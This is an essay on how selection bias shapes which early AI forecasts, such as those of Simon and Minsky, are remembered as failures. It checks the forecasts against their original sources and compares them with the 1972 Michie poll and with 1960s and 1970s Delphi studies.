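# Selection bias in which historical AI predictions are remembered and cited

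## The familiar list of failed AI predictions and the argument built on it

Researchers in artificial intelligence have been forecasting the arrival of human-level AI since their field took shape in the 1950s. Human-level AI means a machine that can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they do it. A handful of the earliest forecasts have had a long second life, because later writers repeat them, nearly always as examples of failure, when they argue about how soon such a machine will come. Most of the handful come from two American founders of the field: Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A reader usually meets these four:

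- Simon, 1957: within ten years a computer will be the world's chess champion.
- Simon, 1960: within twenty years machines will be capable "of doing any work that a man can do".
- Minsky, 1967: "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence will be substantially solved.
- Minsky, as *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970: a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being will exist "in from three to eight years". (Minsky denied having said it.)

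The selection varies a little from writer to writer, but these four forecasts are the core of the familiar list. All have short horizons, where a forecast's horizon is the number of years between when it was made and the date it names. The horizon is ten years for the chess forecast, twenty for Simon's forecast about work, and three to eight for the *Life* quotation. Minsky's "generation" gives no exact figure, but thirty years would be a generous reading. All four are therefore expired forecasts, meaning forecasts whose named date has passed, whether or not they came true. None of them came true on time. The chess forecast, which had the clearest target, came true forty years after Simon's talk, when the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

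The argument that people draw from the list has four steps:

1. These forecasts failed.
2. They represent what AI experts forecast.
3. So AI experts forecast too early.
4. So today's early forecasts deserve a discount.

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reported encountering roughly this argument: the field has repeatedly over-hyped itself, so we should expect today's projections to be over-optimistic too.

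Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. In 1980, no machine could do every kind of work that a man can do. The argument depends far more on premise 2 than its place suggests, because four forecasts from two men are a small sample of the profession, and nobody chose them at random. Premise 2 could still be true. If most of Simon's and Minsky's colleagues expected much the same thing, then the two are fair illustrations and their fame does not make the sample misleading. Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and traced many forecasts to their original sources. He found that some of the earliest researchers do seem to have thought that a couple of decades might be enough, but he also judged that later writers commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known quotations.

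The step from premise 2 to conclusion 3 assumes that the experts of those years can stand for AI experts in general. Muehlhauser put the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and every item on the list falls within those years. By his account, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early failures had made them cautious. So even an unbiased sample of forecasts from the 1960s might be a poor guide to what experts said in 1985 or 2005. Premise 2 and the step to conclusion 3 are the parts of the argument that need testing, and we can test them at least partly against the historical record.

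### The argument in use

The list often appears as teaching material. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an undated course page, has a line headed "Reality" after each quotation. Its stated purpose is to help readers "calibrate our expectations for current AI forecasts". The page contains the whole argument in brief, but premise 2 is left implicit.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a fuller version in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She opens a short history of the field by claiming that overconfident predictions are as old as AI itself, and supports this with four examples. The first is a 1958 *New York Times* report that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks, to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. The others are Simon's twenty-year prediction, Minsky's "generation" prediction, and a 1961 remark by Claude Shannon,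 the founder of information theory, who expected something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little simple perceptrons could do. Official reviews in Britain and the United States were very negative, and funding fell sharply in the first "AI winter". Mitchell describes the same pattern of optimism and disappointment in the 1980s, when companies and governments put money into expert systems (programs built from rules that human specialists write down) and gave up on them by the end of the decade.

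Mitchell then added more recent forecasts to this sequence. In surveys from 2016 and 2018, AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI somewhere between 2040 and 2060. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2008 that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2015 that Facebook aimed to beat human level at the main human senses and at "general cognition" within five to ten years. Mitchell expected the cycle of springs and winters to continue.

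That comparison uses different kinds of evidence for the two periods. For the years around 1960, Mitchell has a newspaper report and three quotations from famous men. For the 2010s there are also surveys, which include researchers who would never have volunteered a date. The comparison is therefore between the most quotable people of one period and typical researchers of another, and it doesn't show whether typical researchers in 1960 predicted dates that were too early. The survey medians were also roughly two to four decades ahead, further off than most of the dates on the familiar list, and none of the median dates has passed.

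Most of Mitchell's paper describes four fallacies that could make anyone too optimistic about AI: treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, assuming that what people find easy is easy for machines, describing programs in words that normally apply to human minds, and supposing that intelligence is entirely in the brain. The paper dates from mid-2021, and its account of what machines could not do applies to that time. The arguments about these fallacies do not depend on the old forecasts, but the claim that experts have in fact been overconfident from the start does.

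The list also appears within the AI industry. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, quotes Simon's twenty-year prediction while explaining why the timing of advanced AI is uncertain. It adds that AI forecasters have "an underwhelming track record", citing an analysis of 95 predictions as well as Simon. It also quotes the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear power "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard conceived of the neutron chain reaction, so its two examples err in opposite directions. Unlike Mitchell, the paper concludes that nobody should bet heavily on any one course of events, and it treats very capable AI before 2030 as plausible.

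A bad record can justify two different corrections. If past forecasts missed in both directions, it makes sense to widen the range of dates. Moving the dates later makes sense only if most of the forecasts were too early. The discount in conclusion 4 depends on that pattern, and a list containing only forecasts that were too early cannot establish it, because whoever compiled the list left out those that were too late.

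People can also doubt early dates for human-level AI because of how current systems work, without relying on failed predictions such as Simon's. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun argues that language models do not plan by searching through possible outcomes with a model of the world, and that the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". He is scathing about small, secretive teams that promise human-level systems within a few years.

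Conclusion 4 is the one that matters most in practice. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that some leaders of the top AI laboratories expect artificial general intelligence, a close relative of human-level AI, within one to four years. If they are right, governments would have to prepare much faster or be left unprepared. The blogger jefftk noted in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026) that by November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was estimating that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, would start in 2027. An official who discounts such dates because "experts always say that" needs to know what experts have actually said.

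### Selection bias and the five stages

Selection bias is the distortion that arises when the feature being studied makes some cases more likely to be noticed than others. Someone who judged a railway by what colleagues mention on arriving at work would conclude that most trains run late, because nobody mentions an ordinary journey. Each story might be true. Similarly, premise 1 could be true, with every forecast on the familiar list both genuine and wrong, while premise 2 is false.

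Before anyone can count a forecast for or against the person who made it, five things have to happen:

1. A person holds a view about when human-level AI will arrive.
2. The person states it.
3. Someone collects it.
4. Others repeat it.
5. Its date passes, so that someone can score it.

Views are lost between the first stage and the second when researchers keep them private, and partly lost when researchers share them but name no year. Two of the optimists Mitchell quotes named no year. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, said that superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime, and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of what programs would do "within decades". No exact horizon can be calculated from either remark.

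It is not obvious in advance whether people with early dates in mind are more or less likely to state them publicly. A bold date may attract an audience that "some time next century" would not. But Muehlhauser cites a history of AI in which older researchers, whose own schedules had failed, warned younger colleagues in the early 1980s against overclaiming. In that climate, someone with an early date in mind might well have kept quiet.

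The contents of a collection of AI predictions depend on its collector's habits and purpose. Muehlhauser examined one collection of individual AI forecasts and found that three groups accounted for about 70 percent of it: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Even if every entry is accurate, such a collection can provide little evidence about the thousands of researchers outside those groups. Patrick Grady's archive of failed forecasts, according to The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, includes predictions that "the calendar has already refuted" and others whose dates are still to come. It would exclude a prediction that came true on time. That is reasonable for an archive of errors, but a reader who treated it as a record of forecasting in general would overestimate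 how often forecasts fail.

Repetition further narrows the record of predictions and can also alter them. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote a paper in 1964 on the first "ultraintelligent machine", but before reading it, jefftk had only seen people cite a single paragraph. In a 1988 column for an engineering magazine, *AI: great expectations*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963, because people would converse in English with neural networks. When Brooks returned to the column in 2025, he looked up the paper by Bernard Widrow that had probably prompted the remark. Its closing paragraph describes a machine that people would teach "with the language of men, not with machine language". Brooks had inferred that this meant English, and he admitted that he had exaggerated Widrow's claims while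 accusing Widrow of exaggeration. He still thought the claims were wildly overblown for their time, but his 1988 version was more specific and more obviously wrong than the paragraph it was probably based on.

Small preferences at successive stages multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 100 experts privately expect human-level AI early and 80 expect it late. Suppose too that an early view is twice as likely as a late one to be stated, twice as likely to be collected once stated, and twice as likely to be repeated once collected. In terms of odds:

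odds among repeated forecasts = odds among held views × 2 × 2 × 2

The odds of early to late forecasts start at 20 to 80 and end at 160 to 80. Two thirds of the repeated forecasts are therefore early, though only a fifth of the experts held such a view and nobody lied or misquoted anyone. With a ratio of one at each stage, the repeated forecasts would match the experts' views on average, and with a ratio below one, early forecasts would be underrepresented. The real ratios have to be estimated from evidence.

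The last stage, scoring, requires a target that people can recognise when it is reached. "World chess champion" is such a target, but human-level AI is much less definite, and forecasters define it differently. Sarma and colleagues ask for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* puts the threshold at the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. For LeCun, human-level AI has all the capabilities of humans. The choice of definition can move a predicted date by decades. In one large survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues cite, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

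A forecast also can't be scored until its date arrives, so short-range forecasts can be cited as failures sooner, whatever people prefer to cite. A 1970 forecast about 1980 has been open to ridicule for more than forty years, but one about 2070 can't be scored for more than forty years.

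## What Simon, Minsky and others actually said

A list of failed forecasts can mislead readers by including forecasts that few other experts would have made, or by misreporting the ones it includes. The two faults can occur separately, since an eccentric can be quoted exactly and a sloppy quotation can make an ordinary researcher look eccentric. Misreporting is easier to check because most of the original texts survive. Muehlhauser often found that secondary accounts of early forecasts did not match the originals.

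A statement counts as a failed forecast of human-level AI only if the person actually said it, gave at least a rough date, and was talking about human-level AI rather than a narrower achievement, and if that date passed without human-level AI being achieved.

### Simon's talk in 1957

Simon made the chess forecast in a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had prepared the content with Allen Newell, his collaborator on some of the first AI programs, so the speech appeared in print under both their names as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

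Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from Simon's talk. Simon mainly argued that computers would soon use rules of thumb to handle "ill-structured" problems, which have vague goals or no known method of calculation. He warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", and mentioned that several computers knew the rudiments of chess. He then made four forecasts for the next ten years.

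Simon defended the four predictions long afterwards. In *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for *Omni* magazine, Stewart (1994) raised the "rosy predictions" of AI researchers. Simon restated all four in changed wording and maintained that every one except chess had come true within the predicted ten years.

| Simon in 1957 | Simon in 1994 | When it came true |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition" | A computer would be "chess champion of the world" | 1997 |
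| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | A computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem" | 1996, if proving alone is enough |
| A computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | A computer would compose "music of aesthetic interest" | No agreed date |
| "Most theories in psychology" will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs | "Most psychological theories" would be computer programs | No agreed date |

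The first two dates follow Sullivan (1997), *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list post that reviewed the forecasts in the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Sullivan noted that the match was not for an official world title, but this is a quibble because Kasparov was widely recognised as the best human player. For the theorem, Sullivan's nearest match was the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that Herbert Robbins posed in the 1930s and software at Argonne National Laboratory solved in 1996. The program supplied only the proof, so a literal reading of "discover and prove" would require a later date. Sullivan could think of no match for the music forecast and found the psychology forecast hard to assess.

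Simon scored his own forecasts much too generously. In the 1994 interview, his evidence for the music forecast was that he had played recordings of two computer compositions from the University of Illinois to several professional musicians, who found them aesthetically interesting. But he had already said in the 1957 speech that the Illinois computer composed music and that "a competent judge" found the result aesthetically interesting, so by that standard the forecast had come true before he made it. The forecast required acceptance by critics and "considerable" value, which is a harder standard to meet. He named no theorem in the interview, and he conceded that one could "quibble about the word most" in the psychology forecast.

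In June 1994, Simon admitted that his 1957 chess prediction had been wrong "by a factor of four" and said it would take 40 years instead of 10. No computer had yet beaten the world champion, so this was a new forecast, for 1997. It came true on time, but it isn't among the AI predictions people usually cite.

People who repeat the 1957 forecasts have introduced errors, not all of which make Simon look worse. Conversable Economist cuts the psychology forecast off after the words "qualitative statements", leaving a forecast that most psychological theories will be either programs or statements in words, which could hardly turn out false. In Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, an old colleague places the chess forecast in 1956, in an inaugural address as the society's president. Others date it from the printed version. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry in an online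 list of failed predictions, gives 1958 for the forecast and 1968 for its target. These date errors don't change the conclusion that the chess forecast failed.

A larger problem is that AGIRecord is a list of failed forecasts of artificial general intelligence, and the chess forecast isn't one. There is some excuse for including it, because a listener in 1957 could reasonably have heard a forecast about chess as a forecast about minds. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck in which the first AI researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue later showed that a machine could play great chess without general intelligence, since it beat Kasparov and could do almost nothing else. The forecast is good evidence that Simon underestimated how long a hard task would take,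 but it gives no date for human-level AI.

Simon also mentioned human-level AI in the same speech. He said that in "a visible future" the problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He named no year, so nobody can score the forecast. Muehlhauser finds the meaning unclear but thinks, given the ten-year forecasts around it, that Simon probably had the next few decades in mind. That is a fair guess about what Simon believed. Within months, the mathematician Richard Bellman criticized the sentence, calling it "irresponsible" to talk of machines that think, learn and create without a careful statement of what the words meant. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him in a book chapter on Simon.

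### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's other well-known forecast is about human-level AI. He made it in 1960 with a horizon of twenty years, so the target was 1980. Many people give 1965 and 1985 instead, as AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* does, because they cite his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which reprinted the sentence. *The Logic Theorist and its children*, a student web page, says he made the forecast in the "late 1960's" for 1985, which also shortens the horizon. The forecast fails on any of these dates. The reprint suggests that Simon still stood by it in 1965, but a collector who lists it under both 1960 and 1965 counts one forecast twice.

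The quotation's context matters more than its date. In the next sentence, Simon wrote that people would keep their "greatest comparative advantage" in jobs that involve flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving, and in services where people need to meet face to face. Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon meant human-level AI, and counts the quotation among those whose hype later writers exaggerate. Whether Muehlhauser is right depends on what "comparative advantage" means.

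In economics, someone has an absolute advantage at a task if they do it better than anyone else, and a comparative advantage if they give up less than others do by spending time on it. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary should still hire one, because each hour the surgeon spends typing is an hour not spent on surgery. Simon applied comparative advantage to computers in another 1960 text, an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, using invented figures that Langlois (2002) quotes in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic and a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, Simon expected the share of bookkeepers in the workforce to fall and the share of stenographers to rise.

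Suppose one clerk moves from bookkeeping to dictation for an hour. The computer then has to do an extra hour's worth of human bookkeeping, which takes it 3.6 seconds, but it no longer has to do an hour's worth of human dictation, which would have taken it 36 seconds. The firm gets the same work done with 32.4 fewer seconds of computer time, so the clerk should take dictation even though the computer is a hundred times faster at it.

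This reasoning does not assume that there are jobs computers can't do. People keep a comparative advantage somewhere even if machines beat them at everything, as long as machine time is scarce enough to be worth saving. Simon's sentence beginning "Technologically" is about what machines will be able to do, while the one beginning "Economically" is about what it will pay to use them for. In a second example, about executives, he compared speeds with "the quality of the decisions being held constant", so he was not imagining machines that did the work badly. The comparative-advantage passage therefore does not weaken his technological claim.

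Simon's choice of jobs gives Muehlhauser's doubt better support. Driving an earth-mover over rough ground sounds like something machines would be bad at, and Simon did write in the essay on corporations that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". Langlois quotes the other half of the comparison, in which Simon said that duplicating the brain's capacity to solve problems and handle information was "not far off" and that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade". In the same essay he expected machines to be technically capable of replacing people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than twenty-five years". Together, these statements from 1960 roughly imply that machines would match human thinking by about 1970, and the eyes, hands and legs some time later but before 1985.

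The original texts therefore make Simon look more optimistic about technology than the familiar list does. His ten-year forecast about the brain is bolder than the twenty-year one and comes closer to predicting human-level AI in intellectual work. It also failed. As Langlois notes, computers did not duplicate human cognitive skills in the seventies.

The short quotation does distort Simon's picture of society. Readers who see only "any work that a man can do" may think he expected mass unemployment by 1980. He expected people to go on working, with more of them in maintenance, design, management and personal service, and Langlois judged in 2002 that these economic predictions had held up remarkably well. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) called automation a "bogeyman" and said the worry would be better directed at population, poverty and the bomb. The familiar list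 includes his technological forecast, which failed badly, but omits his economic forecast from the same year, which did rather well.

### Minsky in 1961 and 1967

In 1961, aged 33, Minsky wrote that he was "very optimistic about the eventual outcome" of work on machine problem solving. He continued, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view.

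Minsky's sentence is plainly about human-level AI or something beyond it. But he wrote only that this "may" happen, so he was not wrong, even though he died in 2016, before any machine had surpassed people in general intelligence. If he had attached a probability, readers could at least ask whether it was too high, but without one the sentence is evidence of his mood. His horizon was also far longer than any on the familiar list, since a man of 33 could expect to live about forty more years.

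Minsky spoke in much the same way at a panel discussion that year, which Muehlhauser quotes. He began "Although I doubt it", then said it "remains possible" that the IBM 704, a room-sized computer of the 1950s, could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. He was describing what the hardware might permit, and he gave no date. Quoted without its opening words, the sentence would look like a foolish prediction.

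In 1967 Minsky made his forecast without a "may", saying he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would still be beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The usual short version quotes only the words about the problem being solved, which a charitable reader could take to mean some technical problem in the research of his day. The part about compartments of intellect rules out that reading, because a machine that could work in nearly all of them would be human-level AI or very close to it.

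Minsky qualified how complete the success would be with "few" and "substantially", and "a generation" left the date loose, but his forecast was still far off. If a generation is thirty years, the deadline was 1997, when the best chess player in the world was a computer but machines still couldn't do most of what people do with their minds. Later writers who quote Minsky's sentence as a failed prediction are representing him fairly.

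### The *Life* magazine quotation

The most extreme prediction on the familiar list also has the weakest source. In November 1970, *Life* published "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to Darrach (1970), Minsky gave the three-to-eight-year forecast "with quiet certitude" and said the predicted machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then begin to educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have powers beyond calculation a few months after that.

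If Minsky said this and meant it, then in the three years since 1967 he had shortened his forecast from a generation to at most eight years. He denied saying it, and Muehlhauser gathered the evidence. Daniel Crevier, in a 1993 history of AI, reported that Minsky "vehemently denied" the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. McCorduck, in her history of the field, also described a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

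Bert Raphael, a researcher on the robot project, also complained about the article. He told McCorduck that he and his colleagues had been "completely taken in" by Darrach's apparent sincerity. Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said that the team had been changing computer systems during the visit and never demonstrated anything. He also said that many of the direct quotations "were imaginary or completely out of context".

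Some of Darrach's errors can be confirmed without anyone's testimony. He spelled the robot's name "Shaky" instead of "Shakey" and called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". He also wrote that the robot, given the right equipment, could travel about the moon for months without a signal from Earth and could decide for itself to lay planks across crevices. According to Crevier, the real Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor.

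None of this proves that Minsky was misquoted. Raphael could vouch for what happened at Stanford, but Minsky worked at MIT, and a reporter who gets a name wrong may still quote a sentence correctly. Minsky also had a reason to disown the remark, which grew stronger each year. His letter would be the best evidence in his favor, since he wrote it before the forecast could fail, but it is known only from descriptions in later books. Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy.

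Minsky's account of what he had believed instead is less convincing than his denial. In the 1997 interview he said that around 1970 he had held to "realism" and shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that view is from 1981. People tend to remember their old opinions as more sensible than they were, and Minsky's wording in 1967, "I am convinced", does not suggest that he allowed for four centuries.

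Minsky may also have said something of the kind without meaning it. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, a revised profile from a day spent with Minsky in 1993, Horgan (2026) recalls a former associate's warning about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances". The associate advised asking Minsky whether he meant what he said, and added that "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it". This is a guess, but a provocative remark over coffee, tidied up by a reporter who wanted a sensational article, would explain both the quotation and the fury. Any of these explanations is a good reason to leave the quotation out when working out what Minsky forecast, especially since he left a signed statement on the same subject from three years earlier.

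Darrach also asked other researchers, and many thought Minsky's timetable "somewhat wishful". He reported that a common response was "give us 15 years". These answers are weak evidence because they are anonymous and rely on the same reporter as the Minsky quote, and fifteen years was also far too short. Still, anyone who trusts Darrach enough to quote Minsky from the article should also mention that other experts in it found him too optimistic.

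Retellings usually leave out both the colleagues and the denial. *This week in The History of AI*, a short item in an online history column, presents the disputed quotation as fact, calling it a "bold claim" that Minsky made in an interview. It also gives the subject of Darrach's article, a robot, as "Shakey the Dog", although it spells the name correctly, which Darrach did not.

### The Dartmouth proposal

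Lists of early overconfidence often start before any of these statements, with the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. McCarthy, Minsky, Claude Shannon and the IBM engineer Nathaniel Rochester wrote the funding proposal in 1955. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of these problems if it worked together for a summer.

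In his talk *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong 2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute said that the people at Dartmouth had more or less predicted artificial general intelligence, or something near it, after a few months of work. He was speaking informally, and he wanted to persuade people to be less sure of their predictions. But he had studied AI forecasts more systematically than almost anyone, and he still turned a hope for progress on part of a problem into a forecast that the whole problem would be solved within months.

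The proposal's list of problems covers most of what human-level AI would require, so a hurried reader can mistake it for a list of promised results. But a physicist could also propose to spend a summer on a topic as big as the origin of the universe and hope for significant progress without promising much.

The organisers may privately have hoped for more than they wrote down. According to a history that Muehlhauser cites, McCarthy said at a reunion conference in 2006 that the workshop had not lived up to his expectations, mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". He was looking back fifty years, and he did not say that he had expected a thinking machine by the end of August, so his disappointment doesn't show how much he had expected. The proposal doesn't show this either, and its phrase "a significant advance" is too vague to score.

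The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that when John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, its goal was to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which Moravec called "then-plausible". Moravec was describing McCarthy's goal twenty-five years later. Even if he remembered it correctly, research leaders often set goals they expect to miss, so we would need a further statement from McCarthy to count this one as a forecast.

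### Which items survive

Of the four items on the familiar list, only Simon's twenty-year forecast and Minsky's "generation" forecast pass all the tests. Simon's less famous ten-year forecast about the brain also passes. Both men published confident forecasts of human-level AI that turned out to be far too early, so premise 1 of the argument does not depend on misquotation. But fewer forecasts support it than the list suggests, and the one on the list with the shortest horizon has the least reliable source.

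| Item | Genuine? | Date named | About human-level AI? | A failed forecast of human-level AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | Yes | Summer 1956 | No, an advance on some problems | No |
| Simon on chess, 1957 | Yes | 1967 | No, one game | No, though it failed as a forecast about chess |
| Simon on the full range of the human mind, 1957 | Yes | None ("a visible future") | Yes | No, nobody can score it |
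| Simon on the brain's problem solving, 1960 | Yes | About 1970 | Yes, for intellectual work | Yes |
| Simon on "any work", 1960 | Yes | 1980 | Yes | Yes |
| Minsky on "our lifetime", 1961 | Yes | Loose | Yes | No, he said only that it "may" happen |
| Minsky on "a generation", 1967 | Yes | About 1997 | Yes | Yes, with a loose date |
| Minsky in *Life*, 1970 | Disputed | 1973 to 1978 | Yes | Not safely |

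## Cautious forecasts from the same years

For 1972, we can use a poll to check premise 2, that the failed forecasts represent what AI experts expected. For the years around 1960, when Simon was making his boldest claims, the evidence consists of scattered individual remarks and one study that touched on AI among many other subjects. Some of this evidence supports premise 2.

### The 1972 poll

Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, published the poll in *Nature* in 1973. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* reported estimates from 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". They estimated how many years it would take to get a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level".

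Michie printed a graph without figures. Stuart Armstrong, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post that he put up on behalf of Kaj Sotala, gives the number of experts behind each answer:

| Years until human-level AI | Experts | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% |

The answers add up to 63, so presumably four of the 67 skipped the question. Muehlhauser's figures, from a table in another 1973 publication, are almost identical: 27 percent for 20 years or less, 32 percent for 20 to 50 years and 42 percent for more than 50. Other versions are less reliable. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in a later paper on expert opinion, printed slightly different numbers as percentages, although they appear to be head counts. *Michie Survey*, a summary by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts,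 says almost all the participants expected to wait more than 20 years, but about a quarter expected 20 years or less.

By 1972, almost none of the polled experts still accepted Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any work by 1980. Anyone who accepted it should have chosen 5 or 10 years in the poll, and only one person did. Those answers would also have fit the disputed quotation in *Life*, whose dates ran from 1973 to 1978. Minsky's 1967 forecast had the support of a substantial minority. If a generation is thirty years, his deadline was 25 years away in 1972, and 17 of the 63 experts chose a shorter horizon.

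The poll also casts doubt on Darrach's 1970 report that AI researchers commonly said "give us 15 years". Two years later, nearly three quarters of the experts polled chose 50 years or more. Darrach may have talked to unusually hopeful people, or he may have favored hopeful answers because they suited his article better.

The median expert chose 50 years. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed how odd this looks given the field's reputation for overoptimism. In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), she compared the poll with later surveys and found that almost all of them had shorter medians, of thirty to forty years. One might have expected the later medians to be longer, since computer scientists in 1972 had seen far fewer years of failure. Grace concluded that researchers had soon moved to something like modern views, and that they "didn't just predict 'twenty years' every year since Dartmouth".

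The weak point in this comparison is the gap between the options. Someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years had to choose 20 or 50, and Grace allows that many such people may have rounded up. We can estimate how much this matters by supposing that the 20 experts who chose 50 years really held views spread evenly between 20 and 50. Seventeen answers lie below that group, and half of 63 is 31.5, so:

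median ≈ 20 + 30 × (31.5 − 17) ÷ 20 ≈ 42 years

On that assumption, the experts of 1972 had about the same horizon as later experts, or a slightly longer one. They were no more optimistic than later experts, but whether they were more cautious depends on how they used a crude set of options.

It is also unclear whom the 67 represent. Michie did not explain how he had found them or how many others had failed to reply, and he described such results as "samples of subjective opinion". *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) uses archives to reconstruct a small conference on the social effects of machine intelligence that Michie organised in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como. Michie gave the participants two copies of the poll's questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last, which suggests that he ran the larger poll himself. He mostly invited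 friends and people from leading AI laboratories to the conference. If he found the 67 in the same way, the poll over-represents committed insiders, who were probably no more pessimistic about AI than computer scientists in general.

Although the respondents as a group expected human-level AI to take a long time, many of them seem to have taken the prospect seriously enough to worry about it. Michie's poll included a question about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called the risk "negligible", but most of the rest called it "substantial" and a few chose "overwhelming".

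### Two studies of future products

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) contains the table that Muehlhauser used. For their own survey of AI experts, Firschein and colleagues made up a list of products that progress in AI might make possible. The experts estimated when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would go on sale, and judged whether its uses were possible and desirable.

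Firschein and colleagues used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation had invented to collect expert opinion without a meeting. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, often with dissenters' reasons, and the experts answer again. Because nobody has to argue in public, forceful or eminent colleagues have less influence, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

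In their abstract, Firschein and colleagues described machines as "still remote" from a level of intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. Yet Powell finds a "strong mood of optimism" in the same paper. The two views are compatible, because an engineer can expect useful products soon and a thinking machine much later. But a writer who collects confident statements about AI from the early 1970s could easily misread the period, because many of those statements are not about human-level AI.

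RAND's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) is the closest thing to an earlier survey on the subject. It collected forecasts from 82 people on six panels, which covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war and weapons. Just over half worked for RAND or advised it. The others included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. For many developments, panelists estimated the year by which the event had an even chance of happening.

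The automation panel considered a machine that could understand standard IQ tests, printed in English, and score above 150. Gordon and Helmer included "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in their sketch of the world in 2000. No machine could achieve such a score in 2000, so the forecast was too early. It was also a little short of a forecast of human-level AI, because a machine might pass such tests and be able to do little else. Still, it shows that people well outside Simon's and Minsky's circle supported early dates for impressive machine intelligence. The science panel was asked to consider a more ambitious possibility, that computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. It appears to have agreed that this would not happen within 50 years, if ever.

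The panels were also too early about technologies unrelated to AI. They did well with a global system of communications satellites, which they expected in 1968. But they expected controlled fusion power by 1986 and a permanent base on the Moon by 1984, and nobody has yet built a fusion power station or a Moon base. They also expected automatic translating machines to be in general use by 1984, when only crude ones existed. If the AI forecasts of the 1960s were too early partly because technology forecasts in general were, they are weaker evidence of a fault peculiar to AI experts.

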